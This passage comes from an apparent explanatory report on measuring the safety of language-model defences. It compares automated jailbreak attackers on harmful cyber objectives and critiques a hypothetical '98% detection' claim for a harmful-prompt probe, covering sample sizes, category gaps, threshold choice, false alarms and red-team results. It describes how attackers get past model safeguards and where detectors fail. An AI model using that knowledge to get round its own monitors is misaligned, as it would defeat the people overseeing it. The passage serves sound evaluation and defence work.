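The result of red-teaming also depends on the attackers' method and the number of queries they can make. Alfano and colleagues compared two automated attackers on 100 harmful cyber objectives, keeping the Beam model's defences fixed. One was the agent they also used to generate training data for Iris, which achieved half of the objectives within 30 queries each. PAIR, an established method that repeatedly revises a prompt, needed 131. With 256 queries, the agent achieved 84% of the objectives and PAIR 54%. A developer who had tested only with PAIR would have thought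 the model much safer than it was. These attacks targeted Beam itself, not the Iris probe, but the same concern applies to detectors.

### Applying the protocol to a 98% claim

A company might advertise a detector with "98% detection, 2% false positives, six categories" without saying how many prompts it tested. If it used 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, the 95% confidence intervals would run from about 93% to 99.8% for detection and from 0.2% to 7% for false positives. With 10,000 of each, both figures would be precise for prompts like those in the test.

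The average could also be high even if the detector did worse on one category. If the six categories are equally large, the detector could have caught everything in five of them and 88% in the sixth. If one category supplied only 2% of the harmful prompts, the detector could have missed every prompt in it. Even if the detector caught everything in all six, that result would be compatible with it failing on more than four in ten of all categories.

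A buyer should then ask where the prompts came from and when the company set the threshold. If the company split each dataset at random into training and test sets, the 98% applies to new prompts from familiar sources. If it chose the threshold after seeing the test scores, both figures probably make the detector look better than it is. Neither figure measures performance on new sources, new families of attacks or later traffic unless the company held out such prompts for testing.

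The 2% false positive rate applies only to harmless prompts like those used to measure it. If those were everyday instructions, the rate for security researchers or clinicians could be many times higher. Even if 2% were correct for real traffic, the detector would raise about 20,000 false alarms in the earlier example of a million exchanges with 100 harmful ones. About one alarm in 200 would be correct, so the detector would be usable only as the first stage of a cascade.

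The claimed detection rate also doesn't show whether the detector prevents any harmful replies that the guarded model would otherwise give. If the model already refuses 98 of every 100 harmful prompts in the test, the detector could flag only those 98 and miss the two that the model answers. It would then reach the claimed 98% without preventing a harmful reply. A text classifier that needs little compute might also detect 98% of the same prompts, in which case the result would be no reason to prefer a probe.

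Suppose the company answers all these questions well, then hires red-teamers who make 1,000 attempts without success. If the attempts were independent, the true success rate could still be about 0.37%. At that rate, an attacker who made another 1,000 attempts of the same kind would have a 97.5% chance of succeeding at least once. The test would provide even less evidence about an attacker who used a method the red-teamers hadn't tried.
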